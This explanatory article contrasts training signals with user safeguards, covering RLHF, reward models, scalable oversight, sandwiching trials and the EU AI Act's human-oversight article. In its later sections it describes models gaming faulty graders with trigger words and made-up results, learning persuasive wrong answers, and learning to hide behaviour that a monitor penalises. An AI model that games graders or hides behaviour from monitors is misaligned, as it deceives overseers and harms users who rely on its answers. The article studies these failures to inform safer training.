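# Training signals and user safeguards: two ways of checking what an AI model says

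## Checking a model's answers during training and during use

People check an AI model's answers to improve the model or to decide whether to act on a particular answer. Suppose a nurse asks an AI assistant how much of an antibiotic to give a patient with failing kidneys, and the assistant replies with the full dose for a healthy adult. That dose is too high because failing kidneys clear this drug slowly.

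In one version of the story, a rater, whom the developer pays to judge answers, compares this reply with several others and marks it down. The developer trains the model on that mark, and the model then gives all users answers of this sort less often. In the other version, the nurse sees an extract from a dosing reference beside the answer, notices that the figures differ, and does not use the answer. Her patient is safe, but nobody at the developer hears of the error, so the model does not change and the next nurse who asks may get the same dose.

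The rater's mark is a training signal, a judgement of a model's output that a developer uses to change the model. The extract is a user safeguard, which is anything that helps the person receiving an output notice its errors, or rely on it to the right degree, without changing the model. The rater and the nurse are both evaluators because they judge the answer, but only the nurse is an end user, the person who asked for it and will act on it.

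The case is invented but plausible. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues asked freely available chatbots for antibiotic doses for patients with acute kidney injury on continuous dialysis. The recommendations varied widely, often disagreed with the published literature and came with made-up citations.

### What training changes

A language model consists of a fixed set of arithmetic operations and a long list of numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the model as layers of simple processing nodes joined by connections, each with a strength called its weight. A question enters as numbers, each layer combines them according to its weights, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The wrong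 dose appears on the nurse's screen because the weights made those digits likely after that question. No single line in the file holds the dose, so the developer cannot correct it by opening the file and editing a line.

Training adjusts the model's weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and after each batch an algorithm changes the weights slightly to make the actual next tokens more likely. The larger model in Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) has about a trillion weights and was pretrained on 30 trillion tokens. A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a large pretrained model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continues with George W. Bush, then Jeb Bush, an executive order and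 a note on the Gregorian calendar. Post-training turns such a model into an assistant, using judgements of its answers.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known way to train on people's judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers. The pretrained model learned to imitate these, which produced a starting model that could keep to the question it was asked.

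Next, the starting model generated four to nine answers to the same prompt, and a rater ranked them. The answers differed because the software draws tokens at random. Four answers to the dosing question might include two that reduce the dose, one that gives the full dose and one that refuses. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, each with a winner and a loser, and ranking nine yields 36.

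No team of raters could rank every answer a model writes in the course of training, so OpenAI trained a second model to predict the rankings. This reward model takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and returns a single number, *r(x, y)*. For each pair in which the rater preferred answer *y*₁ to answer *y*₂, training tries to make the following quantity small:

loss = −log σ( *r(x, y*₁*)* − *r(x, y*₂*)* )

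The function σ turns the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a rater would prefer the first answer. Suppose the rater preferred the reduced dose. If the reward model scores that answer at 1 and the full dose at −1, the difference is 2, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are reversed, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.1, so training changes the reward model's weights much more. In tests, reward models of this kind predicted about 70% of the choices of raters whose judgements were not in the training data, close to the rate of about 73% at which raters agreed with each other.

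The assistant then receives new prompts without human labels, about 31,000 in this case, and writes an answer to each. The reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. (Papers call the model being trained the "policy" and this adjustment a "policy update".) The rater who marked down the overdose takes no part in this step, but her mark still affects it through the reward model, possibly on questions about other drugs that she never read. This reach is the main appeal of a training signal, but it also means a mistaken mark can spread.

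The last piece is a brake. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the raters, and an assistant that trains against it for long enough will drift towards answers that score well for bad reasons. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

*r(x, y)* − β log( π*(y | x)* / π₀*(y | x)* )

Here π*(y | x)* is the probability that the model under training gives to the answer, π₀*(y | x)* is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer ten times more likely, the penalty is about 2.3β, so the change is worthwhile only if it brings at least that much extra reward. This penalty is usually called the KL penalty, after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler. Some recent training methods omit it. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes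 training runs with no KL penalty, and the training objective in *MiMo-V2.6* has no such term either.

Raters preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, the share of answers containing made-up information fell from 41% to 21%. Ouyang and colleagues point out that their raters had not written the prompts and could misread what the customers wanted.

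### Demonstrations and automatic checks

RLHF is one of three main methods in post-training today. Another, supervised fine-tuning, shows the model a question with a good answer, such as a pharmacist's correct reply to the dosing question, and trains it to reproduce that answer token by token. Many of these examples now come from other models. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) used more than seven million training examples at this stage. A person or model judges the answers when selecting examples. For the chat data in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), another model wrote several candidate replies and a reward model picked the best.

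The third method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, it keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a check on the outcome, such as whether the final number matches the correct answer or the software passes its tests. Such a check could grade a dosing question if the developer had a table of correct doses, but it couldn't grade how well a model explains the reduced dose to a frightened patient. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes using automatic checks for tasks with an objective answer and a learned reward model for the rest.

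The share of training that rests on each method is hard to estimate, because the developers of the most advanced models disclose little and the open ones report their training in different units. But RLHF fairly clearly plays a smaller part than it once did. *Nemotron 3 Super* calls verifiable rewards its "primary training stage", with 21 kinds of task and 37 datasets, and adds a separate RLHF stage at the end. For the later Ultra model, NVIDIA trained more than ten specialist models and taught a single model to match them. RLHF was the main method for the chat specialist and a supplement for the one that handles instructions and facts. Xiaomi gave its model only a "short" stage of supervised fine-tuning, then spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning, of which 12.7% went on grading the answers. Lambert, whose book is about RLHF, describes it as "now just one piece of post-training".

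Reinforcement learning may also take a growing share of all training compute, pretraining included. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that the best share for reinforcement learning rises from about 20% to 28% as models grow from 50 million to 680 million weights. Those models are tiny by current standards, so the trend matters more than the exact percentages.

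### What stays fixed once the model is in use

The nurse's conversation does not change the model's weights. If she writes "his kidneys are failing, check again", she may well get a better answer, because the model computes its reply from the text of the conversation, which now includes her words. A colleague who opens a new chat starts without them. Even the same text can produce different answers, because the weights fix only the probability of each token and the software draws tokens at random. Hambrick and colleagues list non-reproducible doses among the dangers they found.

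A developer can later change a model's weights by training it again, sometimes on users' reactions. The developer can also leave the weights alone and change the system around the model, for instance by connecting the model to a drug database.

The nurse sees the answer and whatever the interface shows with it, such as an extract, a link or perhaps a warning. She does not see a reward model's score, the model's other possible answers, or how raters ranked similar ones, but she has the patient's chart, which no rater had. Each answer takes her time to check. In *Integrating Large Language Models Into Patient Health Education*, an interview study, one nurse described revising a model's content and stressing the correct information to the patient. Another worried about what reaches patients "if we forget to check afterwards".

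Developers also run filters and monitors that users don't see. A filter might block the overdose before it reached the nurse's screen. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes using AI monitors to watch a deployed system in place of costly human oversight. These are a third kind of check, because they neither change the model's weights nor help the nurse judge what she reads.

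### Over-reliance and under-reliance

A user safeguard can fail by letting users accept incorrect AI advice or by leading them to reject correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines the first as over-reliance and the second as under-reliance.

| | The nurse follows the answer | The nurse does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **The model is right** | Appropriate reliance: the patient gets the correct dose | Under-reliance: she discards a correct dose |
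| **The model is wrong** | Over-reliance: the patient gets the overdose | Appropriate reliance: she looks the dose up elsewhere |

Training makes a model's wrong answers rarer, while a safeguard affects whether people use the answers they get. A safeguard has to lead people to use the right answers and reject the wrong ones. A stern warning under every answer might stop a nurse from using correct doses as well as wrong ones.

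Over-reliance can be severe even among experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, highlights an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers simulated the product and made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, so hospitals should not expect the same rates, but the results suggest that expertise alone does not protect people from over-reliance.

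The table classifies single answers, but a habit is harder to classify. If the model is right all day, a nurse who copies every dose without checking it will stay in the top left cell. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) would still count her as over-reliant if she trusts the model more than its abilities warrant. An experimenter has to include some wrong answers to distinguish her from a careful colleague.

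### The original problem of scalable oversight

So far the rater has recognised the overdose when she saw it, but often she would not, or would need half an hour with reference books, and training needs thousands of judgements. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) named this problem scalable oversight in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Their example was an office-cleaning robot. Its designers would like to reward it according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can do that for every training example. They instead use measures that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot trained this way may learn to sweep the mess under the rug.

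In 2016, then, the main obstacle was that the designer's way of checking whether the work was good took too many resources to use often. Amodei and colleagues suggested, among other remedies, training a model to predict the result of that check from a small number of examples, which is roughly what a reward model does.

A reward model does not help if the raters cannot judge the answers at all. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) focuses on this problem. It describes scalable oversight as the ability to give models reliable supervision, "in the form of labels, reward signals, or critiques", that keeps working once the models reach human-level performance and beyond. In its example, which comes from the researcher Ajeya Cotra and is close to the nurse's case, a group of people with no medical training try to get a language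 model to give only appropriate medical advice, without consulting a clinician or a medical text.

Cotra proposed studying this through "sandwiching", which uses tasks where the model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model, and the experts only grade the result at the end. Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version with exam questions and with questions about long stories that participants had only five minutes to read. People who could chat with an unreliable assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The trial was small, with 100 questions per task and results from four people on each.

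It also did not change the model's weights. The participants could only talk to the assistant and decide what to believe, like the nurse and unlike the rater. Bowman and colleagues expected that answers obtained this way could later be used to update the model. Researchers still disagree about how much of this kind of work the term "scalable oversight" should cover.

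## How to tell a training signal from a user safeguard

The name of a tool rarely shows which job it does. A developer can use a critique, a score or a thumbs-down button to train a model, to help a user, or for something else entirely. Four questions about the particular use usually sort it out, and they work best in this order:

1. Who judges the answer?
2. What does the judgement change: the model's weights, this one output, or one person's belief?
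3. Does a mistake in judging affect later outputs?
4. Who bears the cost when the judge misses an error?

Knowing who judges a model's output is not enough to tell a training signal from a user safeguard. A developer may use paid raters' marks only to compare two finished models, without changing any weights, and a user who presses a feedback button may be supplying training data without knowing it. The judge's identity still matters because it limits what the judge can see. For example, the nurse has the patient's chart, which the rater lacks.

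You can usually tell a training signal from a user safeguard by what the judgement changes. A rater's mark is a training signal only if it ends up changing the model's weights. The dosing extract beside the nurse's answer is a user safeguard because it changes what she believes about the dose while leaving the model as it was. Some judgements do neither and only determine which text appears on the screen.

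The question about later outputs refers to outputs in other conversations. If the nurse wrongly tells the assistant that a correct dose is a mistake, she may spoil the rest of her own chat but nobody else's. A rater's mistake can spread to other conversations through the reward model.

If the nurse fails to spot an overdose, her patient suffers the harm, and she may hear about it by the evening. When a rater misses one, the harm comes later, to users she will never meet, and it is spread so thinly that nobody is likely to trace it back to her rating.

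### Seven cases

| Case | Who judges | What the judgement changes | Does a mistake affect later outputs? | Who bears the cost of a miss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rater compares two answers with an AI critique beside them | The rater, with the critique's help | The weights, through a reward model | Yes | Later users | Training signal |
| A panel shows the sources an answer cites | The end user | Her belief about this answer | No | The user and whoever depends on her | User safeguard |
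| A notice under the chat reads "can make mistakes" | The end user, if she checks at all | Her belief about answers in general | No | The user and whoever depends on her | User safeguard, probably a weak one |
| A user gives a thumbs-down that only support staff read | The end user | The staff's belief | No | The user | Neither, unless staff use it to warn someone |
| A user gives a thumbs-down that the developer uses as reward | The end user | The weights | Yes | This user and later ones | Training signal |
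| A reward model picks the best of 16 answers before the user sees one | The reward model | This one output | No | The user | Neither |
| A code-review model comments on a change to a program | The reviewing model, then the developer who reads the comment | The developer's belief about the code | No | The developer and the people who use the program | User safeguard |

The two thumbs-down rows describe the same button and, quite possibly, the same user pressing it for the same reason. They differ only in where the click goes, which the user cannot see. The category of the critique in the top row also depends on where it goes. It would be a user safeguard if the hospital's software showed it to the nurse instead of to a rater.

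Using a monitor's verdicts as a training signal can also make the monitor less effective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends using a monitor on AI systems both during training and afterwards, but warns that developers may want to keep its verdicts out of the reward. A system that is penalised whenever the monitor detects bad behaviour may learn to hide that behaviour rather than stop it.

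In the code-review row, the comment protects the developer from a model's errors only if a model wrote the code, which is now common. If a colleague wrote it, the comment is ordinary code review done by a machine, and the developer has to worry about errors in the comment as well as in the code.

The best-of-16 row fits neither category. The model writes sixteen answers to the dosing question, the reward model scores them, and the software shows the nurse the highest-scoring one. The score is not a training signal, because no weights change. It is not a user safeguard either, because the nurse sees one answer without its score and is no better able to notice a wrong dose. She is only more likely to get a good answer, as she would be with a filter that blocks some bad ones.

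Bowman and colleagues tested something close to this as a comparison in their 2022 trial. The assistant wrote 20 chains of reasoning for each question, then answered using the one that a preference model (another name for a reward model) scored highest. Accuracy on the questions about long stories rose from 59% to 67% with no change to the weights, though some of that gain may come from writing out the reasoning rather than from the selection.

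Small changes would move the best-of-16 case into one category or the other. If the developer later trained the model on the winning answers, as NVIDIA did with some of its chat data for Nemotron 3 Ultra, the same scores would become a training signal. If the interface showed the nurse that the sixteen answers contained five different doses, that would be a user safeguard, and perhaps a good one.

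The "No" in that row also needs a qualification. One wrong pick does not influence the next nurse's answer, but a persistent flaw in the reward model, such as a tendency to score longer answers higher, affects every pick it makes.

An error can even spread without touching the weights, and this is why the question about later outputs deserves its own place on the list. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe a method for choosing among the actions that an AI agent proposes while it is in use. Each action *a* in a situation *s* receives the score

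*U(s, a)* − λ Δ*(s, a)*

Here *U* is the agent's own rating of the action. Several weaker overseers also rate it, and Δ adds up how far each of their ratings differs from the rating they give to a cautious default, such as doing nothing. The number λ sets how much the overseers' concern counts, and the system adjusts it after every step:

λ*ₜ₊₁* = λ*ₜ* + η(ℓ*ₜ* − α)

In the simplest case, ℓ is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it did not, α is the rate of harm the operator will tolerate, and η is the size of the adjustment. With α at 5%, one harmful action raises λ by 0.95η and each harmless action lowers it by 0.05η, so it takes nineteen harmless actions to offset one harmful one. If a report of harm is mistaken, the agent will be too cautious for some time, even in unrelated situations, although its weights have not changed.

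### Experiments that look alike

Research on training signals is hard to tell apart from research on user safeguards because the experiments have the same parts. A person judges whether a model's answer is right, usually with some kind of help. The researchers then compare that verdict with a gold label, a judgement they treat as correct because it came from a slower or more expert check.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) recruited people online to decide whether sentences from answers by Google's Gemini were accurate. Some of them saw search results or an AI's reasoning beside the sentence. Almost the same screens could help users check answers, but the researchers wanted to know how to produce better judgements for training, evaluating and monitoring models. They also argue that helping raters is a problem in human-computer interaction, the study of how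 people work with software, and they draw on that field's research on ordinary decision-makers. This is sensible, and it makes training signals and user safeguards even harder to tell apart.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) separate training signals from user safeguards much more clearly in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. They observe that most work on verifying a model's output either uses the verification to train a model or assumes that the checker makes no mistakes. They study a person who must decide whether to accept an answer from a fixed model and who may make mistakes while checking it.

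"Training signals and user safeguards: two ways of checking what an AI model says" compares an ordinary chatbot user to the judge in "consultancy", a set-up from research on AI debate. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge. In a consultancy, a single model argues for one answer and the judge can only question it. Researchers introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate, and in several experiments judges were less accurate with a consultant than with debaters. Ordinary chatbot use therefore resembles the weaker baseline more than it resembles debate. The error rates from those experiments don't carry over to chatbots, because the researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half of the time, and a medical assistant, for example, is hopefully wrong less often.

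Zhang and colleagues also want a user safeguard to give a different kind of assurance from a training signal. A developer with thousands of labels mostly cares how many are right, whereas a user cares about the claim in front of her. In their example, an organiser wants to know whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts. If the schedule has a conflict and she correctly checks one of its *J* requirements, picked at random, she has at least a 1/*J* chance of finding a conflict, however persuasively the model defends the schedule. With 20 requirements, that is at least 5% per check. This chance is low, but it applies to her schedule, whereas a model's average accuracy is measured over other people's schedules.

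### Sandwiching in full

The trial by Bowman and colleagues falls on the boundary between a training signal and a user safeguard. In the full version of Cotra's sandwiching proposal, the model has most of the knowledge a task requires but does not use it reliably. Bowman and colleagues call a model capable if modest effort, such as fine-tuning it or showing it a few examples, would make it perform well. They call it misaligned if it is capable but performs badly when simply asked to do the task.

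The non-experts may train the model or change how they prompt it, and they continue until they are convinced that it works reliably. They may not use anything from the experts, including books. The experts then compare the result with a model that they have supervised carefully. The researchers revise the technique and repeat the test until they can say how often it fails and how harmful the failures would be. They hope to find a technique that works on the first attempt without an expert to check the result, because no expert could evaluate a model that was better than all of them.

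In their simplified version, Bowman and colleagues kept the assistant's 52 billion weights fixed and replaced the experts with the answer keys of two existing tests. One test, MMLU, contains multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other, QuALITY, has multiple-choice questions about stories of about 5,000 words. These stories normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but the participants had five minutes.

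Five hired workers took part in each task. Each worker answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. The software did not pass the question on to the assistant, so the workers had to decide what to ask it. They saw the correct answer after every question.

| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Vote of four people, each working alone | 66.0 | 50.0 |
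| Assistant alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Assistant alone, best of 20 chains of reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the assistant | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Vote of four people, each with the assistant | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The votes give more weight to people who reported more confidence. Bowman and colleagues emphasise a ten-point advantage over the assistant at its best, with 20 chains of reasoning to choose from. The advantage over the assistant as most people would use it was about 18 points on both tests.

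This is encouraging about raters, because the participants used methods that a developer could teach to others. On QuALITY, they asked the assistant for a quotation from the story and then looked for it in the text. On MMLU, they asked it separately whether each of the four options was true or false, restarting the chat between questions so that its earlier replies could not influence the later ones.

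One weakness in the evidence is the choice of participants. Bowman and colleagues dropped one person from each group because those two scored 84% and 89% without help and so were not non-experts. The exclusion follows from the study's design, but they acknowledge that it makes cases where the assistant doesn't help harder to see. Showing participants the correct answers probably did not inflate the scores much, since their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted work. But seeing the answers spared them the hardest part of the real problem, which is deciding without an answer key whether a method has become reliable enough to use.

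The trial provides much less evidence about users. Participants averaged 11 turns of conversation and restarted the chat twice for each MMLU question, and a nurse checking a dose mid-shift will not do that. She also has no list of four options, one of which is sure to be right. And the accuracy figures do not show how much participants over-relied or under-relied on the model, which anyone designing a user safeguard needs to know.

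The findings on confidence are more useful here, and they are worrying. With the assistant, participants' average confidence rose from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. This brought confidence closer to accuracy on QuALITY, but on MMLU the average gap between the two doubled, from 6 points to 12. The group's vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions. Of those 84 answers, 81% were right. The group was equally confident in the roughly 16 wrong ones, so someone who had to act on them would have had no warning.

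The trial provides no direct evidence about the model after training. Bowman and colleagues expected the answers to be useful for training, and they considered success with fixed weights almost as strong evidence as success in the full design. *Confirmation bias* (2025) states the underlying inference that if a weaker system can judge a stronger one accurately, its feedback could improve the stronger one.

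The inference is plausible, but testing it requires a separate experiment that trains a model on the labels and then tests it without human help. Even the best MMLU labels in this trial were wrong 22% of the time. Participants sometimes accepted false claims that the assistant made confidently, and training on the resulting labels would teach the assistant to repeat those claims.

### What "scalable oversight" covers

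The term "scalable oversight" adds to the confusion because its meaning has widened. Amodei and colleagues introduced it in 2016 when writing about training. By 2022, Bowman and colleagues used it to include any technique that lets people "reliably use or train" a model more capable than they are.

Later work uses "scalable oversight" both for training and for checks outside it. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) describes it as a way to train a strong model with rewards from a weak model or a human. Overman and Bayati apply the term to their method for choosing an agent's actions, and stress that the method works at deployment and does not modify training. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, OpenAI researcher Trębacz uses the phrase "scalable oversight in practice" for a model that reviews every code change in the company's internal repositories.

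The word "scalable" is also ambiguous. It can mean that oversight keeps working as answers become harder to judge, or that it keeps up as their number grows. Google DeepMind introduced the term "amplified oversight" to avoid this ambiguity, as Jain and colleagues explain in a footnote. The new term refers to the problem of difficulty, not volume. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sets the target that a person's feedback on an output should be as good as if she understood all the reasons why the system produced it and had unlimited ability to reflect on the right decision. The term still covers both training and use, as DeepMind intends, because it expects people to stay involved in training, evaluation and monitoring.

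Together, the two ambiguities explain an apparent contradiction. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) report in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that there is "no documented case" of frontier AI labs using scalable oversight protocols in production, but Trębacz describes a system that OpenAI uses on all its internal code changes.

Both views can be right. Bodkin and colleagues write about protocols for supervising models that may outperform their supervisors, and they cite experiments on debate as an example of the field's progress. Trębacz is mainly concerned with quantity, and wants people's ability to verify code to grow as fast as AI's ability to produce it. Bodkin and colleagues share that concern. They expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. Their finding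 about the labs is also based on documents, and some labs may well use such protocols without saying so.

The argument for keeping the term for training is that when both uses share a word, people may treat evidence for one as evidence for the other. A debate that helps judges with exam questions may not produce a better model once a developer trains on the verdicts. Developers may like a code reviewer, but that doesn't show that anyone can supervise training on tasks beyond the best experts. The narrow meaning also makes the observation by Bodkin and colleagues easy to understand and rather alarming. They observe that, as far as anyone can document, the companies that would most need these methods don't use them in production, although researchers have discussed them for a decade.

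People who prefer the broad meaning can reply that the rater and the nurse face the same difficulty. Neither can check the answer unaided, and a critique that exposes the flaw would help either of them. Schwettmann (2025) also argues in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that even a model trained to match human preferences perfectly would be part of a larger system, and that after release someone would have to keep measuring how close that system was to failing. What they learned could then improve the reward signals, so oversight of the deployed system would feed back into training.

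The broad meaning of "scalable oversight" is probably now the standard one, at least among people who build these systems, and it captures part of why the work is hard. But it describes a difficulty in judging without specifying what the judgement is for. A claim that a method "works for scalable oversight" could mean that it improves a model's weights or that it improves a person's decision, and readers have to look at the experiment to find out which.

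### "Human oversight" in the EU AI Act

The law uses a similar phrase to mean something different. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". The organisation that deploys such a system assigns someone to oversee it. The provider must enable that person to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The provider must also enable the overseer to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

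Most of the article's legal requirements are for user safeguards. The overseer's judgement changes what she does with an output, not the model's weights. A stop button goes further because it acts on the system itself rather than on anyone's belief. A missed error often harms a third person, such as someone the system has wrongly identified, rather than the overseer or the provider. The article does not oblige a provider to retrain a model when an overseer finds an error, and careful work with raters during training would not by itself meet the requirement.

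As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that companies need for compliance were late. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI inside products that other EU laws already regulate, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

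## What happens when the evaluator is wrong

Suppose the assistant recommends the full adult dose again, but this time adds a confident explanation: the liver clears this drug, so failing kidneys make no difference. The explanation is false, though it sounds like something a pharmacist might say. An evaluator who believes it commits a false acceptance, which means judging a wrong output to be right. (Papers on automatic graders usually call this a false positive.)

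If a nurse believes an assistant's confident argument for too high a dose, her patient gets an overdose, but the model doesn't change. When a rater believes the same argument during training, her approval becomes reward, and the assistant may learn to give confident reasons for wrong doses of drugs she never considered.

One slip among thousands of careful judgements makes almost no difference. The trouble starts when raters make the same mistake regularly.

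### How training amplifies a mistake

The KL penalty makes it possible to calculate where reward training leads. Training raises the average of reward minus penalty by moving probability towards answers where that difference is high. As those answers become more common, their penalty grows, so the gain from each further move shrinks. It reaches zero when the difference is the same for every answer. With β again as the strength of the penalty, solving for the new probability gives

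π*(y | x)* = π₀*(y | x)* · exp( *r(x, y)* / β ) / *Z*

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The appendix to *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) has the full proof. An answer's new share is proportional to its old share times exp(reward / β).

Suppose that 5% of the starting model's answers to dosing questions are persuasive but wrong, and that raters approve 90% of them. The other 95% are correct but sometimes dull or full of caveats, and raters approve 80% of those. If the approval rate is the reward, training multiplies the odds of a wrong answer, initially 5 to 95, by exp(0.1 / β), where 0.1 is the difference between the two approval rates. The multiplier is about 7.4 if β is 0.05 and about 148 if β is 0.02.

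| Share of all answers | Before training | After training, β = 0.05 | After training, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive but wrong | 5% | 28% | 89% |
| Correct | 95% | 72% | 11% |
| Approved by raters | 80.5% | 82.8% | 88.9% |
| Wrong and approved | 4.5% | 25% | 80% |

The approval rate rises by eight points in the last column while the model becomes nearly useless, so a developer who watched only that rate would think training was going well.

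This invented example assumes that the reward model copies the raters perfectly and that training runs to its end point, though real training usually stops sooner. The values of β mean little by themselves because the result depends on the reward gap divided by β. Still, the gap here is only ten points, and a stronger push towards reward makes the result worse. Methods that omit the penalty, including some of the recent ones described earlier, lack this limit, though a developer can still stop training early.

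### When users make the same mistake

If people in the nurse's position are equally gullible, they follow 90% of the persuasive wrong answers, so 4.5% of all answers are wrong and accepted. Without further training, that figure will be the same next month.

Users' errors can still be numerous and connected. Everyone is talking to the same model, and an explanation that persuades one nurse will probably persuade her colleagues, including the one she asks for a second opinion. Out of a million such questions, 45,000 would end with somebody believing a wrong answer. Each error can also spread from person to person, for instance if the nurse writes the wrong dose in the chart and the night shift follows it. But users' belief in a bad answer doesn't make the model produce more of them, unless the developer trains on users' reactions.

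The two kinds of error can also compound. A model trained on the raters' false acceptances makes more of the mistakes that people miss. If the nurses share the raters' weakness, they will accept wrong answers in 25% of cases after training with β at 0.05, even though they are no more gullible than before.

### Random errors and consistent errors

A rater who is often wrong can do much less damage than one who is wrong less often but always in the same direction. A rater so tired that she clicks the wrong button 40% of the time, whatever the answer, would approve 60% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. Because she would still approve correct answers more often, training on her judgements with β at 0.05 would cut the share of wrong answers from 5% to about 0.1%. The raters in the table misjudged only 23.5% of the answers, but training on their judgements raised the share of wrong answers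 to 28%.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work this out for a common form of reinforcement learning, which compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces the ones with above-average rewards. They summarise a grader's reliability in one number:

*J* = 1 − (false acceptance rate) − (false alarm rate)

A false alarm here means rejecting a correct answer. If the errors are random, wrong answers disappear when *J* is above zero and come to dominate when it is below zero. At exactly zero, the model learns nothing. Above zero, noise affects how long learning takes but not the final result. Rad and colleagues found the same change at zero when they trained a small model to write Python programs and deliberately corrupted the test results. *J* is 0.2 for the tired rater and −0.1 for the raters in the table.

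Random errors mostly average out, but they can still reduce accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty graders. In one study, a model reached 72% on a mathematics test after researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, compared with 76% without errors, but another model collapsed when 30% were reversed. In a different study, reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered scores by 3 to 4.7 points. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors also lower final accuracy when training has a fixed budget or a drift penalty. The penalty matters because noise narrows the reward gap between right and wrong answers, so the penalty holds the model closer to where it started, as the formula above shows.

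A good average can also hide a consistent error. Suppose that 80% of answers are correct, 19% are clumsily wrong and 1% are persuasively wrong, and that raters approve 80% of the correct answers, 10% of the clumsy errors and 90% of the persuasive ones. Overall, the raters accept only 14% of wrong answers, and *J* is fairly high at 0.66. But with β at 0.02, training nearly eliminates the clumsy errors and raises the persuasive ones from 1% of answers to 65%.

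*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) produced this effect on purpose. The researchers trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with a grader that accepted any output containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to open with it and then mostly did the sum correctly, but their accuracy stalled below its normal level. When it was "python", they learned to write Python-like code followed by a made-up result, and accuracy fell to almost nothing. Gupta and Joshi report accuracies of 85.6% with a correct grader, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python". Accuracy could collapse even when the grader accepted very few wrong answers at the start, so a developer who measured the grader's error rate before training would have had little warning.

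Training spreads a kind of mistake only if the model sometimes makes it and it earns more reward than the alternatives. Two other results fit this pattern. A grader that rejected correct answers in a certain format only delayed learning, because the models switched to another format. Gupta and Joshi found that a trigger word did not spread when it earned the false reward only half the time.

Hiring more raters reduces only random errors. Averaging 100 independent judgements cuts their random error to a tenth, but it doesn't reduce a preference for confident explanations that the raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply this argument to working conditions. If long spells of stressful work shift many raters' preferences in the same direction, averaging won't remove the shift, and it will reach the reward model. They propose a plan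 to test this hypothesis and do not claim to have found the effect in any particular model.

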